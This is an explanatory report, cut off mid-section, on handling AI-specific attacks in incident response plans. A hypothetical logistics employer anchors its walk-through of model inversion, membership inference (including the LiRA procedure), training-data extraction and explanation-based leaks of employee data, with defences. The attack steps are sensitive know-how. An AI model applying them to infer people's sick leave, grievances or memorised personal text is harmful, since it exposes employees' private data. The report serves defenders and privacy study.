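# AI-specific threats in incident response plans: model inversion, data poisoning and prompt injection against systems holding employee data

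## Employee data in machine-learning systems, and what an incident response plan does

An incident response plan is an organisation's written procedure for detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and recovering from security incidents. Most plans were designed for networks, laptops and databases. Employers now also use machine-learning systems on employee data, meaning personal data about applicants and current and former staff, such as pay, reviews, sick leave and grievances. These systems rank applicants, estimate who is likely to resign and answer staff questions, and they keep traces of this data in places that a plan for databases does not list.

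This report focuses on three kinds of attack on such systems. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers it has learned) to infer hidden facts about a person or to reconstruct training records. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data that a system learns from or looks up. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though its author had no authority to give it one.

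### Three systems and how they work

Tarn Logistics, a hypothetical employer, has 5,000 employees, most of them in the European Union. Joan Pereira has planned shifts there for six years. Her personnel record includes her salary, her reviews, 19 days of sick leave last year for a back injury, and a grievance against a former manager.

Tarn's resignation-risk model takes fields from a personnel record and returns the probability that the person will leave within a year. It got its formula by training. A program starts with arbitrary weights, which set how much each field counts, and predicts what past employees did. It compares the predictions with what happened, shifts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In a very simple version the finished model computes

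z = −2 + 0.05 × (sick days) − 0.1 × (years of service) + 0.8 (if there is a grievance)

and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For Pereira z is −0.85, which gives 30%. Without the grievance it would be −1.65, or 16%. The word "grievance" appears nowhere in the output, yet the grievance nearly doubles the number that her manager sees.

The résumé ranker began as a general language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Tarn fine-tuned it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised set of 40,000 past applications, each with the recruiter's decision to interview or reject. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file called an adapter. Tarn fine-tunes the model again every quarter on the latest decisions, so each quarter's decisions shape the next version. OWASP, a non-profit that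 publishes free security guidance, says in its *AI Exchange* that few organisations train or fine-tune generative models themselves, because of the cost and expertise required. An employer that buys a finished ranker still depends on files of this kind, but the vendor holds them.

Tarn's HR assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched when a question is asked. Tarn never retrains the model, which gets facts about the company from these documents. Tarn cuts its policies, tickets and personnel files into passages. A second model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but with only two, the question "how long can I stay off with a bad back?" might become (0.9, 0.1), the sick-leave policy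 (0.8, 0.2) and the travel-expenses rule (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the question's numbers by the matching numbers for each passage and adding the results gives 0.74 for the policy and 0.18 for the expenses rule, so the assistant fetches the policy. It puts that passage and the question in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model writes an answer.

The assistant is also an AI agent, a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps and can call tools. When the model's output contains a request to send an email, ordinary software sends the email and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. The assistant's memory consists of notes it can save for later conversations. OWASP compares agents to voice assistants that can send emails, and says people would want one to check before sending a thousand emails.

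### Where one record comes to rest

A model artifact is anything that building or running a model leaves behind. Pereira's record started in the HR database, and parts of it are now in the following places.

| Place | What it holds of Pereira's |
|---|---|
| Training sets | A row for each year with her pay, sick leave and grievance, and whether she stayed; her old job application with the recruiter's decision |
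| Weights, saved training stages (checkpoints) and adapters | No row of her own, but a slight influence on the numbers, and possibly some of her text in a form that the model can repeat |
| Embedding index | Passages from her file and her tickets, each with its embedding |
| Prompts and logs | Questions by and about her, the passages that the assistant fetched, and its answers |
| Agent memory | Notes that the assistant saved about her |
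| Vendor's servers | Copies of prompts and answers, for as long as the contract and the settings allow |

Ordinary use creates more copies. Suppose a manager asks whether Pereira can take night shifts in February. The assistant fetches the passage about her back, answers that she cannot, emails the shift office to say why, and saves a note for next time. Details of her injury are now also in Tarn's prompt log, the vendor's log, the assistant's memory and at least two mailboxes. If HR later corrects the entry in its database, none of those copies changes automatically.

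### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security teams sort harm by whether it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Data are confidential if only people with permission can read them, have integrity if they are correct and nobody has changed them without authority, and are available if people can get them when needed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises any of the three without lawful authority. The definition also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law or security policy.

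The definition is wide. It does not wait for data to leave the building, and it needs no outside attacker: a recruiter who pastes personnel files into a chatbot that company policy forbids has caused an incident. (Whether the same event is a "personal data breach" in European law is a separate question.)

Machine learning extends the idea of integrity in particular, to cover a model's behaviour as well as stored data. OWASP divides attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting, and puts the integrity of that behaviour under deceiving. An applicant who gets Tarn's ranker to favour one résumé makes the shortlist wrong without altering any HR record.

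### The response lifecycle in a payroll theft

The guidance by Nelson and colleagues is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 version presented incident response as a cycle of four phases, from preparation to post-incident review. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a separate team could usually resolve one within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the revision spreads the work over six functions. Govern, identify and protect are continuous, while detect, respond and recover make up the response itself. Lessons are applied to all six as soon as someone learns them. The revision leaves out detailed technical instructions because they differ too much between organisations and change too often. Many organisations put these instructions in playbooks, each of which sets out the steps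 for one kind of incident.

For example, in an ordinary theft, an attacker tricks a payroll clerk at Tarn into typing a password into a fake login page. At 23:40 on a Thursday, the attacker signs in, exports the payroll table (5,000 rows of names, salaries and bank details) and changes the bank account in eleven rows.

Much of the response depends on what Tarn did months earlier. Under the govern function, it decided who may shut down payroll, which notification laws bind it and what its payroll vendor must disclose. Under identify, it drew up an inventory listing the classification, owner and location of each data set, so that responders can tell what an intruder could have reached. Under protect, it limited each account to the access its owner needs, kept logs and tested its backups.

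Detection starts with two alerts, one for a login from an unfamiliar country and one for a full-table export four minutes later. An analyst connects them and phones the clerk, who was asleep. The analyst then checks the facts against Tarn's written criteria and declares an incident.

In the respond stage, an incident lead classes the case as a data breach and prioritizes it over an infected laptop reported earlier that evening. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. The team could gather evidence by leaving the attacker connected for a while and watching, but this gives the attacker time to do more damage, and under the guidance the legal department should discuss it first. Tarn instead disables the clerk's account and secures the logs as evidence. It then checks for other victims, because otherwise it may underestimate the incident and let it continue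 elsewhere. It finds that two more clerks typed their passwords into the same page. Tarn notifies its employees, and the authorities where the law requires it.

To recover, the team checks Wednesday night's backup for signs of tampering and compares it with the live table. Eleven accounts have changes that no employee requested. The team restores only those eleven rows, adds a second login step, and confirms with the head of payroll that the next run will pay the right people. It declares the incident over once the criteria for closing it are met and writes an after-action report.

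### Assumptions that machine-learning systems strain

Experts differ on how much of established incident response practice applies to AI systems. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that data leaks already fit that practice, while attacks on a model's integrity, model theft and manipulated inputs fall largely outside it. Several of them work for firms that sell AI security services, an interest they disclose. They drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, and their judgement rests on expertise rather than a count of incidents.

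In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) see less need for change. They apply the same six functions to AI, and for securing AI systems they find standard practice sufficient for declaring, escalating and eradicating incidents. They give top priority to data inventories, root-cause analysis and preserving evidence. The profile is a preliminary draft, and NIST still listed it as a draft in August 2026, when it published Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026). On this view, Tarn can keep its sequence of steps but not some of the assumptions made in the payroll case.

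One assumption is that stolen data is a file whose contents the team can list. Tarn could count the payroll rows and write to everyone in them. If the attacker instead copies the weights of the resignation-risk model, the file in the simple version above contains four numbers, and none of them belongs to Pereira. A larger model has millions or billions of numbers, and Tarn could not work out from reading them whose data an attacker could recover. The closest thing to a list of victims is the training set used for that exact version, if somebody kept it. Megas and colleagues therefore ask organisations to maintain the provenance of their datasets and to track new kinds of metadata, including changes that a training program makes to data in memory. Leaks through a model are thus less familiar than other leaks, although Gekker and colleagues count leaks as familiar ground.

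The payroll team could also reproduce the fault, because the same query from the same account returns the same rows. A language model usually picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so the same question can bring a different answer. For this reason, CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition, calls for keeping the raw outputs. If Tarn's assistant gives away a colleague's salary in one out of 20 tries at a certain question, the probability that ten independent test runs all come back clean is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Tarn would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the leak even once, assuming nobody has changed the index or the prompt since the complaint. The resignation-risk model gives the same score for the same record as long as its weights are unchanged. Retraining replaces the weights, though, so an investigator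 has to know which version was running. Megas and colleagues want the evidence to include the training settings, the date of training and the version of the dataset.

Restoring the backup after the payroll theft corrected eleven bank accounts, but the attacker still has the stolen file. A backup may help even less with the résumé ranker. If someone slips false recruiter decisions into the training data in January and Tarn notices in November, the spring, summer and autumn versions will all have learned from them, and their backups will have the same flaw. Megas and colleagues advise testing backups and earlier models regularly for degradation and, where the AI is itself a defence tool, for poisoning. In the simplest cases they describe, a team recovers by restoring data from a backup. In harder ones it rolls the software back to an older version, and in the hardest it retrains the model completely.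 Retraining needs a clean training set, so Tarn would first have to find the false decisions among its 40,000 applications.

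## Model inversion: inferring facts about a person from a model

Model inversion is the use of a model's outputs or weights to learn about people, and it takes two forms. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows most of a person's record and uses the model to guess a missing field, such as whether the person took long sick leave. In reconstruction, the attacker starts with little more than a label, such as a name or "resigned", and builds an input that the model strongly associates with that label. The result may be a typical example of the label or something close to an actual training record.

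Sources define "model inversion" differently. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) uses the term for both attribute inference and reconstruction, while *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for reconstruction. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction as three separate attacks, but NIST's catalogue groups all three under "reconstruction". A vendor and a customer can therefore mean different things by "model inversion" in an incident report.

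### The warfarin attack

The term "model inversion" comes from work on a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers had fitted a linear formula that predicts the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medication and variants of two genes. Medical teams usually publish such formulas but keep the patient records private. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, asked whether someone who had the formula and knew a patient's dose could infer the patient's gene variants.

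The attacker also knows some of the other fields in the patient's record, how common each value of each field is, and how large the formula's errors usually are. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Complete the patient's record with one possible variant of the gene.
2. Run the formula on the completed record and note the predicted dose.
3. Work out how probable the patient's real dose would be if that prediction were the right starting point, given the usual errors.
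4. Multiply the result by how common the variant is.
5. Repeat for every variant and choose the one with the largest product.

In symbols, the attacker picks the value v that maximises

P(v) × P(y | v, known fields)

where P(v) is the prior probability of the value, before anyone looks at the model, and y is the observed output. If several fields are missing, the attacker adds up the products over all their possible values.

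For one of the genes, always guessing the most common variant would have been right for 36% of patients. The attack raised accuracy to as much as 58%, about five percentage points below that of a model trained on the real records specifically to predict the gene. For the other gene, always guessing the most common variant was already right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model did better. A model can therefore use a field as an input without an attacker being able to recover it.

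### The same calculation at Tarn

Suppose Tarn's dashboard flags everyone whose resignation score is 25% or higher, and a manager wonders whether a flagged employee in another department has had long sick leave. Across the company 5% of staff have. The model flags 60% of them and 15% of everyone else. Of 5,000 employees, 250 had long sick leave and 150 of those have a flag. So do about 713 of the other 4,750. The probability that a flagged person had long sick leave is therefore

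(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.03 / 0.1725 ≈ 17%

The flag more than triples the probability, from 5% to 17%. The rule in the warfarin attack would still predict "no long sick leave", because 0.95 × 0.15 is larger than 0.05 × 0.60. A manager who treats every flag as a sign of illness will be wrong about five in six of the people flagged, which is a separate harm.

An exact score reveals much more. Joan Pereira's manager sees her score of 30%, and knows that she has been at Tarn for six years and has filed a grievance. If the dashboard lets him test hypothetical records, he can enter hers with no sick days, then one, then two, and so on. The formula returns 29% for 18 days, 30% for 19 and 31% for 20, so he learns that she took 19 sick days. If he did not know about the grievance, both 19 days with a grievance and 35 days without one would fit, and he would have to weigh how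 common each combination is. Tarn's formula has only three inputs, and a model with fifty, many of them unknown to the attacker, would leave far more possible records.

### Survey answers and faces

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) moved from medicine to commercial prediction services. One target was decision trees, which sort a record through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint with a prediction. Customers of the prediction service BigML had published trees built from surveys, and anyone could download them along with the number of respondents at each endpoint.

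One decision tree was trained on a survey about steak and risk-taking, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. Of the 332 respondents in the experiment, about 57 had said yes. Using only the tree's predictions, the 2014 method identified 14 people as having cheated and was right about 12. A new version also used counts of how often each combination of answers occurred among respondents, and it found 12 people with no false accusations. On a much larger survey, which asked about watching X-rated films, using the counts cut the share of accusations that were false from about 60% to zero, but the attack found fewer than 1% of the people who had said yes. Its overall accuracy on that survey was slightly worse than answering "no" for everybody, so average accuracy hides the risk to the few people it identified, all of whom had said yes.

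The other target was a face recognition system trained on the faces of 40 people. Given a picture, it returned a confidence score for each name, and the attack used those scores to reconstruct a person's face. The attacker starts with a blank image and one name, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the confidence for that name, makes the changes and repeats. An attacker who had the simplest model's weights needed 1.4 seconds on average. People who saw the result next to five photographs picked out the right person in up to 87% of the cases where that person was among the five. Two more complex models produced blurrier faces, which people identified less often.

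The faces were recognisable because each class contained one person. Tarn's resignation-risk model has two classes, people who stay and people who leave, and a reconstruction of "leaves" would be a blend of hundreds of former employees. It might show that grievances and sick leave raise the score, but it would not contain Pereira's record. A face-recognition clock at the warehouse gate has a class for each employee, so inversion could reveal individual faces.

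### Whether the model adds anything

The main objection to the research on attribute inference is that the attacks reveal general facts about a population, as statistics is meant to do. If long sick leave correlates with age, job and shift pattern, anyone with the right statistics can guess at Pereira's sick leave without using Tarn's model. The guess would be just as good for someone whose record never entered the training data. Statisticians have used a similar technique, imputation, since the 1970s to fill gaps in survey data by predicting the missing answers from the others.

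Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the objection by giving the same task to attackers with and without access to a model. They trained two neural networks on 50,000 records each. One predicted surgical procedures from Texas hospital data, and attackers tried to identify Hispanic patients (28% of the records). The other predicted high incomes from US census data, and attackers tried to identify Asian respondents (6%). Every attacker had a sample of complete records from the same population and ranked 10,000 people from the training data by how likely they were to have the attribute. Attackers with access to the model combined it with imputation from their sample. The table gives the share of the top 100 who had the attribute.

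| Data and size of the attacker's sample | No model | Confidence scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 5,000 records | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Hospital, 500 records | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Hospital, 50 records | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Census, 5,000 records | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Census, 500 records | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Census, 50 records | 55% | 60% | 73% |

With a large sample, the model added nothing. With a small one, confidence scores added a little, mostly within the margin of error, while the weights often added a lot. An attacker with the weights can look at individual neurons inside the network. This attack found the ten whose activity rose most reliably when a record had the sensitive value, and used their activity as a score. (Imputation on the census data did worse with 500 records than with 50, so the exact size of the gap there deserves some caution.)

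The objection therefore holds for much of the earlier research but not for stolen weights. The weights could still be revealing either facts about the population or traces of particular records. To find out which, Jayaraman and Evans identified the hospital patients whom the attack on the weights exposed but imputation missed, about 39 in an average run. They deleted those patients' records and retrained the network. The attack still exposed about 23 of the 39, though the new network had never processed their data, and it newly exposed about 11 other people. The attack also worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data, at 49% and 48% for the hospital records. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran it only on networks trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record and so tends to make the two results similar.

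Other models do reveal more about the people in their training data. The warfarin attack was about three points more accurate for patients in the training data, and the attack on the survey trees was far more precise for respondents whose answers were used to train the tree than for other people. A tree that sorts a few hundred people into many small endpoints comes close to storing them individually. Tarn can run the same check by attacking the model for employees whose records trained it and for similar employees whose records did not, then comparing the success rates. A higher rate for the first group means that the model exposes particular records. If the rates are the same but the attack still beats imputation, the model exposes patterns in the workforce.

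The distinction makes little difference to the person concerned, as Jayaraman and Evans point out, but it matters for the response. If the model exposes patterns, deleting Pereira's record and retraining won't protect her. The training set also won't list everyone at risk, because the attack works on someone who joined Tarn last month.

### Groups that are easier to attack

Kabir and colleagues think that comparisons with imputation make attribute inference look less harmful than it is. An imputation attacker needs complete records from a population that matches the training data, and few outsiders have them. On Adult, a standard set of US census records, imputation guessed the hidden field correctly for 74% of people when the sample matched, and for 65% when the sample had a different mix of people. Attacks that only queried the model, without a sample, reached 70% to 71%. The fair comparison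 depends on the attacker. An analyst in Tarn's HR department already has matching statistics, whereas a line manager or an intruder probably does not.

An average over everyone hides large differences between groups. An attack works best where the hidden field is closely linked to the model's prediction, and that link is stronger in some groups than in others. Among Tarn's warehouse pickers, for instance, 10% might have had long sick leave, and the model might flag 80% of those and only 5% of the rest. A flag on a picker would then mean a 64% probability of long sick leave, compared with 17% for the company as a whole.

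The attacker can find such groups without knowing anyone's true value. For each person, Kabir and colleagues query the model once with every possible value of the hidden field and record how much the confidence score changes. In a group where the field matters a great deal, the score changes a lot, and in different directions for people with different outcomes. They rank groups, such as occupations, by the size of this effect and attack only those at the top. On the Adult dataset, this raised accuracy from about 70% for everyone to 82% for the most exposed tenth, and to 87% when they combined occupation with other fields. Imputation from a matching sample, aimed at groups in the same way, reached 82% and 78%.

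In a hospital data set, the targeted attack was right every time for the most exposed 1% of records. However, the researchers had set the strength of the link in each group when they drew that sample, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often such groups occur. The figures from the Adult data are the better guide because the researchers did not alter that data.

### Explanations beside the score

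HR software may show why a score is high as well as the score itself. A common method uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between one person's score and the average score among the fields in the record. For a formula like Tarn's, applied to z before the conversion to a probability, the usual calculation is simple:

contribution of a field = its weight × (the person's value − the staff average)

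If the average at Tarn is 5 sick days, Pereira's 19 days contribute 0.05 × (19 − 5) = +0.70. Two of her colleagues can work out her sick days from her report without knowing the formula. One had 3 sick days, and his report shows −0.10 for sick leave. The other had 9, and hers shows +0.20. The six extra days add 0.30, so each day adds 0.05 and the contribution is zero at 5 days. If they then see a screenshot of Pereira's report with +0.70 beside "sick leave", they can calculate that she was off sick for 19 days. They can also infer that she filed a grievance if the number beside "grievance" is positive.

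*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, four of which concern inversion. In one of the four, Luo and colleagues applied much the same method as Pereira's colleagues to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted their own records to learn how fields relate to Shapley values, then used the Shapley values in other people's reports to infer the fields in those people's records. Toma and Kikuchi showed that the recovery is exact when the model is a linear regression and the Shapley values are exact. Commercial tools generally return approximations, so an attacker usually gets an estimate.

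A leaked explanation report can expose someone who was never in the training data, so protecting the training data does not help. Limiting queries also does little once a report is in a mailbox or on a shared screen. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that organisations should treat an explanation report as sensitive data in its own right, with restricted access, a retention limit and an audit log. Switching explanations off only partly reduces the risk, because an attacker who can query a model often enough can compute similar explanations from its predictions.

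### Labels, scores and stolen weights

How much an attacker learns depends heavily on what the system reveals. Pereira's manager knows her years of service and her grievance, and can test hypothetical records on the system. The manager could narrow down Pereira's sick leave as follows.

| What the dashboard shows | Sick leave that fits |
|---|---|
| A flag for scores of 25% or more | 15 days or more |
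| Her score to the nearest ten points (30%) | 15 to 23 days |
| Her score to the nearest point (30%) | 19 days |

An attacker who sees only a model's labels can therefore still infer a range. Jin and colleagues measured such a range on a model that marks insurance customers as high-risk. Their attacker knew everything about a customer except age, saw only the label "high-risk", and tried different ages to find the youngest that would still receive it. The search had a fixed upper limit of 60, and the median range was 23.5 years wide. That is a weak inference for most purposes, although it could be enough for someone near the edge of a range.

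They then tested a defence that makes thousands of slightly altered copies of each record, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer, so small changes to the input rarely change the output. The median range grew by six years to about 30, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%, which is a poor trade-off. The defence worked much better against an attack that reconstructed faces using only labels, cutting its success rate from 73% to 4%. At a milder setting, the face classifier kept 98.4% accuracy and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Differential privacy reduced the attack's success to a similar level only when the classifier's accuracy had dropped to 61.7%.

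Rounding the scores is a simpler defence. In the 2015 experiments, Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 prevented attackers who could only send queries from reconstructing a recognisable face. They did not test attackers who adapt to the rounding, and later attacks need only labels, so rounding does not stop them. At Tarn, rounding to whole points would have given no protection, while rounding to tens would have left nine possible values.

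Rounding and averaging don't help if someone steals the weights, because both happen in the software around the model, and a thief can run the model without that software. The thief also faces no query limit, and the attempts don't appear in Tarn's logs. A manager who tries forty versions of Pereira's record on the company's system, however, leaves forty nearly identical queries in the logs.

Protection against stolen weights has to come from the training, and the results are mixed. In the hospital experiment, neither deleting the exposed records nor differential privacy stopped the attack, because it relied on patterns in the population. In the warfarin study, strong differential privacy stopped the attack, but the noise made the dosing so poor that the simulated risk of death and other serious outcomes rose by up to 26%. Kabir and colleagues had more success choosing training records so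 that the link between the hidden field and the outcome was equally strong in every group. This lowered the attack's accuracy from 74% to 63% for the most exposed group in their census data. The method removes the advantage of targeting a particular group, but the attack still works to some extent on everyone.

Tarn could also remove sick leave from the model. The manager's calculation would then fail, because changing the number of sick days would no longer change the score. But other fields may carry the same information. Someone with a back injury may also have moved to lighter duties or given up night shifts. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex from a model's explanations even after removing those fields from its inputs and training data.

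## Membership inference, memorised text and embeddings: other ways records leak

People often confuse three other kinds of leak with model inversion. Suppose someone wants to find out about Joan Pereira's grievance. With model inversion, they could infer from her resignation score that she probably filed one. With membership inference, they would work out whether her record was in a model's training data, which would reveal whether she filed a grievance if Tarn trained that model only on grievance files. With training-data extraction, they would get a language model to output text it memorised in training, perhaps a sentence of her complaint. With embedding inversion, they would turn the embedding of a passage from her file back into words.

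The attacks also put different people at risk. Model inversion can expose even people outside the training data. Membership inference and training-data extraction expose people whose details were in that data. Embedding inversion exposes anyone mentioned in the stolen index, even in a passage that Tarn added yesterday.

### Was this record in the training data?

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones. The simplest membership inference attack therefore classes a record as training data if the model's error on it is small. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. On an even mix of training pictures and new ones, the attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of pictures with the smallest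 errors, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because some pictures are so easy that a model gets them right whether or not they were in its training data.

Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), compares the model's output with the outputs expected for that particular record.

1. Collect data similar to the training data and train many "shadow models" of the same type, half of them with the person's record and half without it.
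2. Run every shadow model on the record and note the probability p that it gives to the true outcome. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which makes the results roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Calculate the average and the spread for each half.
4. Run the real model on the record. Divide the likelihood of its result under the "with" curve by the likelihood under the "without" curve.
5. Conclude that the record was in the training data if the ratio is above a chosen threshold.

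Suppose Tarn trains a model only on grievance files, to predict from job, pay grade and length of service whether a person who complains will leave within a year. A payroll clerk knows these facts about Pereira, and knows that she stayed, but does not know that she complained. For shadow models trained with her record, the converted probability of "stays" averages 2 (a probability of 88%). For those trained without it, the average is 1 (73%). The standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups. Tarn's real model returns 90%, which converts to 2.2, so the ratio is

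e^(−0.2² / 0.5) / e^(−1.2² / 0.5) = e^2.8 ≈ 16

The result is about 16 times as likely if Pereira's record was in the training data as if it was not. Everyone in that data filed a grievance, so her presence there would reveal that she filed one. The prediction alone would not reveal this, because the model returns a prediction for anybody.

Membership is less sensitive in Tarn's other models. Being in the resignation-risk model's training data shows only that Pereira has worked at Tarn, which her colleagues know. Being in the résumé ranker's training data shows that someone applied for a job at Tarn, which they may be hiding from their current employer.

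The clerk would also need to train the shadow models on realistic grievance records, which few people outside HR have. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for the photographs at about six minutes each, which takes about 26 hours on one machine.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone with certainty, and at a company of Tarn's size that would be five people.

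They therefore judge an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of training records it correctly identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly flags). On the photographs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training records and the simple attack identified 0.0%. Their average accuracies were closer, at 64% and 59%.

How far to trust a positive result also depends on how many of the candidates were in the training data to begin with. If that share is π, the probability that a positive result is correct is

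π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this formula to a cautious attack and to one with better average accuracy.

| | TPR 10%, FPR 0.1% | TPR 60%, FPR 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Positive result correct if 1 in 10 was a member | 92% | 14% |
| If 1 in 100 was | 50% | 1.5% |
| If 1 in 1,000 was | 9% | 0.15% |

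If 500 of Tarn's 5,000 employees had filed grievances, the cautious attack would correctly flag about 50 of them and wrongly flag four or five other people. If only five had filed, it would wrongly flag about five people and have about a 41% chance of flagging at least one who had filed.

Real attacks on well-trained models may do worse. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained models with standard measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training records much better than new ones. On a table of purchase records, the closest of their data sets to HR data, LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. The model's accuracy on new records fell only from 94.9% to 93.2%. At 0.8%, a positive result would be correct about 48% of the time if one candidate in ten was a member.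 (Carlini and colleagues consider these purchase records too simple to generalise from, but the drop on photographs was also large, from 10.3% to 2.7%.)

An attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing the real model's scores on its training data. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models alone, false positives rose above the intended rate and varied widely. Repeating the training also produced very different lists of flagged records. Tarn should therefore not treat the records flagged by one run of LiRA as its list of victims after an incident. Jebreel and Sánchez add that an unreliable result can still do harm by giving someone a reason to investigate a person further.

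One suggested check, which doesn't require running an attack, is to divide the model's average error on new records by its average error on training records. The further this ratio is above 1, the easier it is for an attacker to tell which records were used in training. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the original purchase model had a ratio of just 1.7 and the LiRA attack still identified 4.5% of its training records.

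### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the program caps how far any one record can shift the weights, then adds random noise. The guarantee is that the probability of any given result with a record in the training set is at most e^ε times its probability without that record, plus δ. Engineers usually make δ tiny, such as 0.00001, so ε matters most.

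The limit on membership inference follows directly. Take "the attacker concludes that Pereira was in the training data" as the result. Its probability when she was in the data is the true-positive rate, and its probability when she was not is the false-positive rate. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and this holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The table shows the limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

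| ε | Highest possible TPR | Positive result correct, at best, if 1 in 10 was a member | If 1 in 1,000 was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% | 5% |
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

At ε = 1, even a perfect attacker learns little. At ε = 8, the formula caps the attacker's true-positive rate at 298%, which rules nothing out because a rate can't exceed 100%. The guarantee only restricts attackers at false-positive rates below about 0.03%. Jebreel and Sánchez call a privacy budget meaningful when ε is at most 1. A model with ε = 8 may still resist existing attacks, but the guarantee doesn't show that it will.

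A vendor that quotes ε should also say what counts as one record. The resignation-risk model's training data has six rows for Pereira, one for each of her six years. If ε = 1 protects each row, the protection for all six together is only ε = 6, and the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 40%. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for companies, where sensitive facts often appear in many related files and protecting a whole group of files takes so much noise that the model becomes useless.

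### Text that a model can repeat

Membership inference indicates whether a record was in the training data, but a language model can sometimes output the record itself. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how often this happens after fine-tuning. They trained adapters for two small open models on emails from Enron, a defunct energy company whose internal emails are public. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained a phone number with 14,500 ordinary ones. Half of the emails with phone numbers appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and let it continue with the most probable words. The table shows how often each model produced every digit correctly.

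| Model | Once in the training data | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 billion weights) | 34% | 38% | 68% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen (1.5 billion weights) | 45% | 61% | 88% | 90% | 94% |

Each column from two repetitions upwards is based on 250 numbers, so differences of a few points mean little. The emails are public, so some of the numbers may also have been in the models' original training data, which would inflate the rates. Even so, deleting duplicates would not be enough, because the models reproduced a third or more of the numbers that appeared only once.

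The attacker in this experiment knew the preceding text word for word. HR forms make that easier, because anyone who has seen Tarn's absence form can type "Employee: Joan Pereira. Reason for absence:" and let the model continue. The attacker would then have to tell real answers from invented ones, and the model's probabilities help. Given one correct and one incorrect phone number, the model assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 91% of the time.

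Larger models repeat more of their training data. In a separate test on passages that had each appeared once in the original training data, Al Sahili and colleagues extracted 20% from a model with 125 million weights and 71% from one with 6 billion. The test's creators had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

Extraction and membership tests can also flag different records, so Tarn would have to run both. Hayes and others, cited by Al Sahili and colleagues, found that the records most vulnerable to membership inference were not necessarily the easiest to extract.

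### Details that appear only in the inputs

Tarn's résumé ranker could leak a résumé even though it learns to output "interview" or "reject", because it began as a general language model and can still produce text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using models that learned to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' names were in the summaries but not in the plans.

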